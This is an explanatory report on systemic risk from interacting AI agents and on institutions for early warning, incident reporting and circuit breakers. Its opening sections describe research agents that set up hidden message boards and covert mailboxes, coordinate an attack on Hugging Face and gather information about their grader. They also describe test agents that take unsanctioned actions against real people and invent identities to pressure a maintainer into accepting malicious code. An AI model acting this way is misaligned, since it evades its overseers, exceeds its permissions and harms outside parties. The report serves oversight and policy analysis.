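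Training probably contributed to this tendency. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. When it reviewed old training runs, it found that agents had sometimes also used improvised channels and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one run that helped produce the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

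The timing of the attack suggests that the agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% of them joined the attack. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed that Hugging Face's servers could be made to return files, and then it rose within hours. Copies of one model with similar tasks are unlikely to have turned to Hugging Face on the same morning without a signal, though they might all have thought of it eventually.

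The agents also divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe the grader. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets left small programs that sent information about the grader to those still running. They risked failing their own tasks and gained nothing from the result. This is fairly strong evidence of emergent behaviour, because the group learned something no member could have learned alone, and OpenAI had not designed any of them to do this.

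The agents' use of folders as personal mailboxes apparently began with two independent inventions and then spread through imitation. On 9 July an agent created a folder as its mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and others began to use its mailbox. Another agent later looked at a mailbox of this kind and deliberately copied it.

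The group also affected how agents treated the rules. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Occasionally, other agents held one back. An agent that wanted to email a real researcher first asked the board for objections and dropped the plan when another agent objected. One agent refused to join the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did, and that none tried to alert a human.

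The shared model and tasks probably made the agents ready to cooperate, while the board determined what they did together and when. This fits the result of *Ex Machina*, where copies of one model that couldn't communicate did not all act alike. Rerunning the test with the board closed, or with a mix of unrelated models, could separate the two causes, but this is harder now that OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

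### What the investigators could not determine

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreement with the company excluded the questions of how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover these questions and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

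The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was examining, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The main counts are more reliable than the findings about motives, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the investigators' report. They state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

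The investigators could not establish how much the cooperation helped the agents. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader. They overwrote one another's work and spread confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The investigators still thought the group had reached some goals that even a single long-running agent probably could not have.

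The investigators don't know why the attack lost momentum. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's leading coordinators had stopped running. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs. This was luck, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack.

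### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

OpenAI hasn't published the exact number of agents it launched, so it is hard to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month and published its totals. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

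| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference between models is large, but the ten runs are not independent events. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

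Some runs also influenced others, although AISI had started them separately. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The usual way of calculating a margin of error assumes that runs don't affect each other, so it would make these percentages look more precise than they are.

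Impossible tasks contributed here too. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed to succeed, so fixing impossible tasks would probably reduce such behaviour but not end it.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is outside these tests, or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

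Developers can also share a risk by hiring the same tester. Incidents at Meta and Google both arose in tests run by the security company Irregular. If a contractor prepares its tests in the same way for every client, one mistake can affect all of them, which is called a common-mode failure. Two incidents are not enough to establish that this happened, because a company that runs many hazardous tests will have more accidents than others even if it is careful. But both developers depended on Irregular, and a list of each developer's models would not include that dependence.

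### Warnings that nobody put together

Researchers had foreseen the general danger. By March 2026, Irregular had published a report on whether AI agents could decide on their own to carry out a cyberattack. It described an agent taking offensive action against its own owner without being told to.

OpenAI also had more specific warnings. On 26 May agents in an unrelated training run used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board, and the staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July heavy use by agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July,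 a day before the new boards appeared.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It explains that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI did not foresee the attack, but only because it had not put together the relevant information, most of which it already held. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no way of knowing what OpenAI's agents had been doing in May and June.

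People also had time to intervene. Almost three days passed between the first request for help on the main board and the first command that agents ran on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Even a much slower alarm could have come in time, which was not true of the flash crash.

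### What one owner could do

The incident only partly fits the claim that connected systems can fail even when each part works. Together, the agents acted in a way OpenAI had not expected, and the damage spread from one company to another. But the parts were not working as designed. The agents knowingly broke their instructions, the software store had security holes, and the barriers meant to keep the agents apart failed.

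The incident gives even less support to the idea that nobody could stop such a group. Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests itself and began to do so on 20 July, but it needed more than a week to find every copy. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, then found one more version running on 29 July.

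Stopping the agents also didn't remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, agents built on a different research model found decryption material and code from the earlier runs in the software store and used them to regain administrator access to the store. The second group could do this without any contact with the first because both had access to the same storage.

These incidents are weak evidence of how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software around its commercial products can make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. Even if that reduction holds up, the expected number of attempts would return to about the same level once customers ran a hundred times as many agents.

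OpenAI owned every agent on its message board, and AISI operated every agent in its runs. If the agents on the board had belonged to ten companies, each company could have stopped only its own agents, and Hugging Face would have had to identify all ten companies. Such agents could meet on a site like GitHub, where any company's agents can read public messages. However, the agents in both incidents had a strong reason to cooperate, because they were trying to pass the same test. An agent booking travel for one company and an agent buying supplies for another would usually have much less to gain from helping each other.

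## Monitoring and early-warning institutions

To give early warning, people must collect signals, judge whether the signals point to a coming failure, warn someone who can respond, and get that person to act. OpenAI failed at the second step. It held most of the information it needed to foresee its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but nobody put it together. Forecasters did put the information together before the European heatwave of 2003, but the authorities failed to act on it, and people died because of the lack of preparation. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds only 41% of the time.

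An institution that monitors connected AI systems may also have to compel companies to hand over data, because they own much of what is relevant. Its warnings must reach somebody with authority over those systems.

### Who watches now

| Institution | Steps it performs | Data it can compel | Whom it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor | Collects and sorts | None | Nobody directly |
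| Financial Stability Board | Collects, interprets, warns | None itself, though its members can question the firms they supervise | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, by persuasion |
| EU serious-incident reporting | Collects; authorities can then interpret and act | Reports from certain AI providers | Those providers, by order |
| EU scientific panel | Interprets, warns | None itself, but it can ask the Commission to demand information | The Commission's AI Office |
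| UN scientific panel | Interprets published research | None | Governments, by persuasion |
| US–China incident channel | Warns | None | The other government |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, launched its AI incident monitor in 2023. Software searches the world's news for events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. This is cheap and covers many countries, but journalists usually write about harm after it has happened. Such a monitor could not have detected the outage linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, until a newspaper reported it two months later.

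In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reviewed how its members monitor the adoption of AI in finance. Most were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data and common definitions. The Board can suggest what members should measure, but it can't order a bank or an AI company to provide data. It also runs a confidential early-warning exercise with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) twice a year, so it already has a way to warn finance ministers and central bank governors.

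The UN General Assembly created its 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's main product is a yearly summary of existing research, which must be relevant to policy but not recommend specific policies. A yearly summary may suit slow changes, such as growing dependence on a few providers, but it can't help with an hour-long run on infant formula.

The United States announced the incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios. The two governments also agreed to a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. A channel like this could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. But it covers only one of the four steps, and only after one government has learned of the incident and decided to share it.

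### The EU's reports and alerts

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest existing duty to report. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or employment, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied draft guidance on these reports, lists early detection of risks among their aims. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, a Polish newspaper's guide to the rules, lists the harms that count:

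- death or serious damage to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

A provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents or disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A report comes too late to warn the first victims, but it may help other users of the same system.

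The duty to report incidents was due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include incident reporting, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI filed a report after the attack on Hugging Face, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this one was reportable. One difficulty is that most of the activity came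 from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that tools a developer intends only for internal use remain largely outside any formal regime.

The July amendments also centralize some incident reporting. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office will be the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports. It could then notice the same fault in several of a company's products. But if four firms in four countries build high-risk systems on another company's model, their reports may still go to four national authorities, and someone would have to compare them to find the shared cause.

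The Act's scientific panel of independent experts could do some of that comparing. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. No other institution in the table can so directly warn someone with the power to act, although the Commission doesn't have to use that power. But the alert must concern a model, and when many ordinary models cause trouble by reacting to one another, the panel may have no single model to name.

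### One system and one cause

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports assumes that an incident is caused by one system and happens once. Their counterexamples include German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms raised margins by reacting to one another, and a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its work into tasks that looked harmless individually, so that no single task was clearly reportable. They want the guidance to recognise interactions between systems and cumulative harm, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report incidents.

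Defenders of the Act can answer that it already covers such cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the Act deliberately regulates AI systems by what they do, whatever their design, and so addresses the risks of agents in principle. The reporting duty gives this some support because, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. A provider could therefore have to report an incident to which several systems contributed.

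This reply addresses the legal problem better than the practical one. In the infant-formula case, each provider would check its own agent, find it working and have no reason to connect it with empty shelves at pharmacies that buy elsewhere. An agent that orders stock probably isn't a high-risk system, so nobody would have to report anything. The critics want the guidance to recognise interaction, which would change little here. They also ask for outside reports, which would help more because a pharmacist can see the shortage without knowing its cause. The postponement gives the Commission more time to make both changes.

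### When most warnings are false

Reports from more people also bring more false alarms, which are a serious problem when real crises are rare. Suppose a crisis has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a warning system detects 90% of crises but gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years there would be about 10 crises, and the system would detect 9. It would also sound the alarm in 99 of the 990 calm years. Only 9 of its 108 warnings, about 8%, would be right.

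A warning still raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 1% to 8%. Whether that justifies acting depends on the response. In the following example, a crisis costs 1,000, and people can choose between a mild measure, such as a temporary cap on orders, and a drastic one, such as switching off every purchasing agent for months.

| Response | Cost each time | Loss avoided in a crisis | Net gain over 1,000 years, acting on every warning | Net gain over 1,000 years, acting every year |
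|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and reversible | 5 | 500 | +3,960 | 0 |
| Drastic | 100 | 900 | −2,700 | −91,000 |

The mild response only breaks even when used every year, but it clearly pays when used only after a warning, even though eleven out of twelve warnings are false. The same warnings don't justify the drastic response, although it prevents more damage. In general, acting on a warning pays if the response costs less than a twelfth of what it would save in a real crisis.

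The mild response can also allow time for a second check. If that check is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first, it confirms about 8 of the 9 real warnings and 10 of the 99 false ones. About 45% of the confirmed warnings are then real, which is enough to justify even the drastic response. But two checks are not independent if they use the same data or rely on AI models that make the same mistakes.

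Fast systems need far more accurate alarms because they have to be checked more often. A warning system that checks once a day can be wrong on only about one calm day in 3,500 if it is to raise a false alarm in no more than 10% of calm years. One that checks an automated market every minute would need a much lower error rate per check.

An effective response can also make warnings look less accurate than they were. If a cap on orders prevents a run, the records contain a warning and no crisis, as they would after a false alarm. Officials who judge the warning system by those records may start to ignore its warnings.

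### The record in finance

Economists have tried to predict financial crises for decades. After the Asian crisis of 1997, Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo of the IMF tested how well three of other economists' pre-crisis models would have worked for someone using them in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third was somewhat informative but not reliable.

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel compared 107 countries after the 2008 crisis and could not link most of the commonly cited causes to which countries suffered most. They concluded that early-warning systems deserved scepticism, since such systems must predict when a crisis will come as well as which countries it will hit. Their study left out contagion between countries, so it doesn't show how well a model of those links would have done.

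Robin Greenwood and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), using data since 1950. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, a crisis followed within the next three years about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% in normal times. Most of these warnings were still false, but the share was far lower than in the example above. The pattern comes from past data and may predict future crises less well. Establishing it also took decades of crises in dozens of countries, and no comparable record exists for networks of AI agents.

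The IMF's own evaluation office found in 2011 that the Fund had given few clear warnings before the 2008 crisis. It blamed groupthink, a belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to have such a crisis, and incentives that discouraged staff from expressing contrary views. Better models would not have been enough to overcome these failures to interpret signals and pass on bad news, and an AI monitor could easily repeat them.

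After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors adopted an extra capital requirement that they can raise while credit grows unusually fast and lower later. The Bank of England cut this requirement from 1% to zero in March 2020, when the pandemic began. Supervisors can act on a warning that may prove false, because holding extra capital costs banks something but is less drastic than closing a bank.

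### Reporting capabilities before they cause harm

One of the earlier proposals for AI, the Federation of American Scientists' 2024 *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, would collect reports before any incident occurs. It focuses on dangerous abilities that developers discover in their models, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

It divides the work among *finders*, *coordinators* and *defenders*. For example, a company might find that its new model can break into simulated computer systems by itself. The company would report this to a coordinator in the US government, who would pass the report to the agency responsible for protecting infrastructure from cyberattack. That agency would check the claim, then arrange for infrastructure companies to use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before anyone else has the same ability.

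The Federation proposed the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, as the coordinator. The bureau would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Reporting would be compulsory for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most reports would at first come from five to ten companies. The President and the National Security Council would coordinate the response to threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people.

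Unlike most others, the plan covers all four steps and names someone to perform each. However, it relied partly on reporting under an executive order. The plan warned that a new administration might overturn the order, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its threshold also depends on what a single model can do, so purchasing agents of modest ability would never cross it, whatever they did together.

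### Safety buffers modelled on bank supervision

Mehta, a researcher at MATS Research, extends the Federation's scheme to risks that build up across several developers. The proposal covers AI systems that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated. Its two layers are a reporting system and safety requirements that tighten as risk rises.

In the reporting layer, developers and outside testers report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and flaws such as hidden backdoors. A coordinator ranks the reports and sends them to working groups that have agreed in advance what to do, such as cutting a system off from the network. The coordinator also looks for patterns that no single developer can see. For example, it would issue an alert if the same method of bypassing safeguards worked against systems at two or more companies within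 one reporting period.

The second layer uses three measures, which Mehta applies to an invented model. The first estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved. It multiplies the computing power used in training by scores between 0 and 1 for autonomy and reach:

3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The coordinator puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, although the model initially seemed to fall below that threshold. Because the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, the coordinator uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25, and gets 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

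The second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The total is 588, short of the required 1,000. To close the gap, the company would need about 1,370 more hours from its own staff but only 412 from fully independent testers with full access, so it has a reason to give outsiders that access.

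The third measure is how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. The hypothetical model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, so it loses write access to the company's software pipeline, gains no new users or tools, and must undergo an independent evaluation. These restrictions are easy to reverse, so they suit a system whose warnings are often wrong.

All the numbers are illustrative. The first measure scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry, so if every developer doubled its systems' autonomy at once, every score would stay the same. Mehta considers this relative scoring suitable for supervising a whole sector, but it partly hides the kind of joint build-up the scheme is meant to find. His proposed index of how fast the industry's total risk is growing would have the same problem. He supplements it with results from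 capability tests, which might reveal increases that the scores miss.

The signal for shared weaknesses might also fire too often, because methods that defeat one language model's safeguards often work on others. Mehta does not estimate the false-alarm rate.

He acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. No equivalent of a bank audit exists for a model's capability, and nobody reprices an AI laboratory's risk every day as investors do a bank's. A central bank can lend to stop a panic, but no institution could undo the spread of a misbehaving model. He also concedes that the scheme could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than it is. In response, he proposes treating the measures as estimates to correct through trial exercises, and starting with a voluntary pilot because the American agencies he has in mind have no power to demand reports.

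### Watching from outside the companies

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI, security and open-source investigation, and propose an international body to look for signs that AI systems have escaped human control. The body would not rely on developers' reports. It would leave the response to its warnings to others, because the researchers believe one institution would do both jobs badly.

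The monitor would collect transcripts that users post of AI systems deceiving or manipulating them. It would also search public internet records for unexpected connections or copies of a system, and compare what an agent told its operators with what it did. The interviewees also suggested looking for agents that do far more than their task requires or use very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. But only three of them assessed these behavioural signs, and diligent agents doing legitimate work might routinely do far more than their task requires.

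Bollinger and colleagues have the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run advanced models. In their summary, they write that outsiders can do this without privileged access. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that most of the necessary data is not public and that cloud companies are unlikely to share it voluntarily. This second assessment seems more plausible. They see regulation as the only realistic way to obtain the data in the long run.

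The incidents of the following month provide informal evidence about outside monitoring. OpenAI's agents planned the attack on Hugging Face through folders in an internal software store, where no outside monitor could have seen them. But in the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others, which a monitor could have found. Outside monitoring may therefore work best once agents have begun to act beyond their owner's systems, when there may be little time left to prevent harm.

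The proposed monitoring body would need an estimated $50 million for its first two to three years. Charitable foundations would provide most of it, with a limit on the share from any one donor or region, so that neither AI companies nor a single government could control the work. This would protect the body's judgement. It could collect and interpret signals and publish warnings, but it would have no authority to make anyone share data or act.

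### Deciding when to alert other countries

A monitor also needs a rule for deciding which incidents are serious enough to pass on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for involving other countries, arranged as a series of questions. The first questions are whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether any exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. Some events, such as the theft of a model or its developer losing control of it, lead to immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt. Otherwise, the assessor asks whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is reversible. The last question covers near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

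In a test on ten incidents, the criteria led to escalation in five, a lower-level alert in two and no international action in three. They worked best for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause and were harder to apply to harm that accumulates. In one such case, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. The case passed the threshold only because the criteria allowed assessors to count the images together.

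Gomez and colleagues argue that existing laws miss many such cases. California's SB 53 sets thresholds for a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, and has no rule for adding up smaller incidents. EU rules do require financial firms to combine technology incidents that share a root cause.

This grouping would help detect a common-mode failure, such as four wholesalers all misled by the same forecasting model. It may help less with a cascade, where each agent reacts to a different event and the reports share no obvious cause.

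Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring ongoing harm for abnormal changes in its rate, much as banks accept a certain level of fraud and investigate when losses exceed it. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alarm triggered by any such harm would therefore sound constantly. To set a useful threshold, companies would first have to agree on what to count and then measure it continuously.

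Ten incidents can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. Gomez and colleagues chose them mostly from high-risk areas, but a working system would have to sort through many minor reports. Other assessors might also have answered some questions differently.

### Why companies hold back data

Developers see most warning signs first, but Gomez and colleagues think developers have the least reason to report them. A report can reveal a company's trade secrets, expose a weakness to rivals and prompt regulators to investigate, while other people get most of the benefit of the early warning.

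The proposals try to change those incentives. The Federation of American Scientists would exempt reports from freedom-of-information requests, protect whistleblowers, and borrow from a cybersecurity law that shields companies from certain legal claims when they share information. Mehta would ask for evidence about capabilities and security, but not for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or users' data. His rule of assuming the worst about anything a company leaves out gives companies another reason to disclose. There is a precedent in aviation, where an international rule cited by Gomez and colleagues has investigators examine near misses without assigning blame.

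Companies take more care when they expect to pay for accidents, so protecting them from blame weakens that incentive. Legislators could protect the act of reporting while leaving the company liable for the harm.

Compulsory reporting addresses developers' unwillingness to disclose incidents, but it does not help when they are unaware of them. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not have led it to discover the attack sooner. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion much earlier, which is a good reason to collect reports from victims as well as developers.

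### Whether governments would cooperate

Even accurate reports are of little use if governments hide or ignore them. Galaz, Tallberg and colleagues (2017) argued that the recommendations in research on "globally networked risks", the term in the title of Helbing's 2013 paper, rest on naive assumptions about how states and other actors behave internationally. They called for more attention to what social scientists know about international institutions, norms and legitimacy. They were writing mainly about environmental risks, but the same assumptions would be just as risky for AI.

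Past events give their criticism some support. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government concealed the danger, making no public announcement for almost three days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments can have reason to conceal a danger. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries responded by banning flights from the region. Channels between rivals can also fail when tension is high. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

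Mehta doesn't expect every country to join, but he thinks common standards among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would already discourage companies from moving to avoid the rules. Bank supervision offers a precedent, since the Basel Committee agrees on standards that each country applies through its own authorities. Mehta also considers the danger that a government might use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. To prevent this, he would limit by law how officials may use the data and require legislators to renew the system periodically.

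States can also change how they behave. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. International health rules list a few diseases, including smallpox, that a country must report even if it has only one case. Gomez and colleagues modelled their conditions for immediate escalation on this list. It gives governments less discretion to play down an event, but it doesn't remove their fear of being punished for reporting one. For the US–China channel, a promise not to retaliate against a country that promptly reports an accident might matter as much as the definition of an incident.

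An AI failure may be easier to conceal than a reactor accident. Swedish instruments could measure the fallout from Chernobyl without Soviet permission, but a failure inside a company's computers may leave nothing for another country to detect.

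## Measures that limit the spread of an unforeseen failure

People can limit the damage from a failure they didn't foresee if they put safeguards in place beforehand. A household fuse, for example, cuts the current whatever caused the overload, so the electrician who fits it doesn't need to predict the cause. Helbing's 2013 paper lists several design principles of this kind. They interrupt a failure at different points, and some are of little use against common-mode failures.

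| Principle | Example for the infant-formula wholesalers | Effect on a cascade | Effect on a common-mode failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent backup | Staff can order by telephone | Restores service but doesn't stop the spread | Restores service if the backup lacks the shared flaw |
| Diversity | Each wholesaler uses a different forecasting model | Some agents may not react | Keeps all four from making the same mistake |
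| Limit on size | Each factory supplies one region | Caps the total damage | Caps it only if the regions don't share the flawed model |
| Breaking point | An agent stops at twice its normal orders | Cuts the chain at that agent | Limits the harm each agent does |
| Friction | The manufacturer changes its price once a day | Gives people time to intervene | Helps if it slows the update that carries the flaw |
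| Fewer links | Agents can't message one another | Reduces how many others each failure reaches | Little, unless the link leads to the shared component |

A backup helps only if it fails at different times from the main system. Suppose a bank's payment-checking system and its backup each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If both systems run on the same AI model, and that model causes half of each system's failures, both fail on about two days a year. Helbing therefore advised designing and running a backup on different principles from the main system. Buying a second AI model may not be enough, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

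He expected diversity to help with forecasting too. When parts differ, the weakest fail first, and their failures can warn people that the whole system is becoming unstable. Identical parts may give no such warning.

Releasing a software update in stages can limit the damage if the update is faulty. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty 2024 update to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But delay can also weaken security. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in the speech *Agents of change* that attackers can study a released patch to find the weakness it repairs, then attack firms that haven't installed it.

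Helbing preferred to isolate damaged parts during a cascade. Where that would take too long, he recommended weak points, like a car's crumple zones, that break first and do little harm when they break. He said people had often neglected these precautions in finance and other tightly connected systems, but he did not estimate their cost.

### Market halts in 2020 and 2016

American stock markets have a circuit breaker that covers every exchange. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. A halt interrupts the automatic selling that falling prices trigger, and traders can use the time to check the news and raise cash. It can't correct a mistake that many traders' models share, but it gives people a little time to notice one.

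The 7% halt came into force four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date | Start of the halt (New York time) | Fall in the index by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index did not fall as far as 13% on any of these days. The halts didn't end the decline, and prices reached their lowest point on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many bonds as necessary. A working group organised by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and found no significant rush to sell as the index approached 7%. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody knows what those days would have been like without it. Still, the episode shows that a halt doesn't always make a panic worse.

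In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On the first trading day, 4 January, the index fell far enough to trigger both halts. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying that its harmful effects outweighed its benefits.

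Economists call the likely mechanism the magnet effect. Suppose the market closes when the index is down 7%. The index is now down 6%, and an investor needs cash today. Selling now means accepting 1 less than the shares seem to be worth, but having to wait until tomorrow because the market has closed would cost 4. Selling now is better if the chance of a closure is above 25%. Each such sale pushes the index closer to 7% and raises the chance of a closure for everyone else.

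The Chinese design made this worse. Only two percentage points separated the first halt from the closure, compared with 13 in the United States. Buyers were also scarce, partly because Chinese rules prevented investors from selling shares on the day they bought them. Worries about the currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also contributed to the fall.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, shows in a mathematical model that a trading halt can make prices more volatile as they near the threshold that triggers it, which makes the halt more likely. AI agents might strengthen this effect. The language models in *Ex Machina* correctly calculated how many redemptions would make it worth leaving the fund, and trading agents could make a similar calculation about a halt. Keeping the threshold secret would deprive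 them of a known level to sell ahead of, but firms would find it harder to prepare. Helbing suggested a transaction fee that starts when markets fall. This would also create an incentive to sell early, but a weaker one, because a small fee costs less than being unable to sell.

### A kill switch for faulty AI models

Firms can already stop their own trading programs, and EU rules require them to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. But a firm may act too slowly. In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program, which cost it more than $460 million.

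In June 2026 Breeden asked whether regulators need similar guardrails across a whole market, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She presented this as a question for research rather than a plan, and did not say what would trigger them, who would operate them or what they would leave running. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets of AI agents to learn which features of the agents cause herding.

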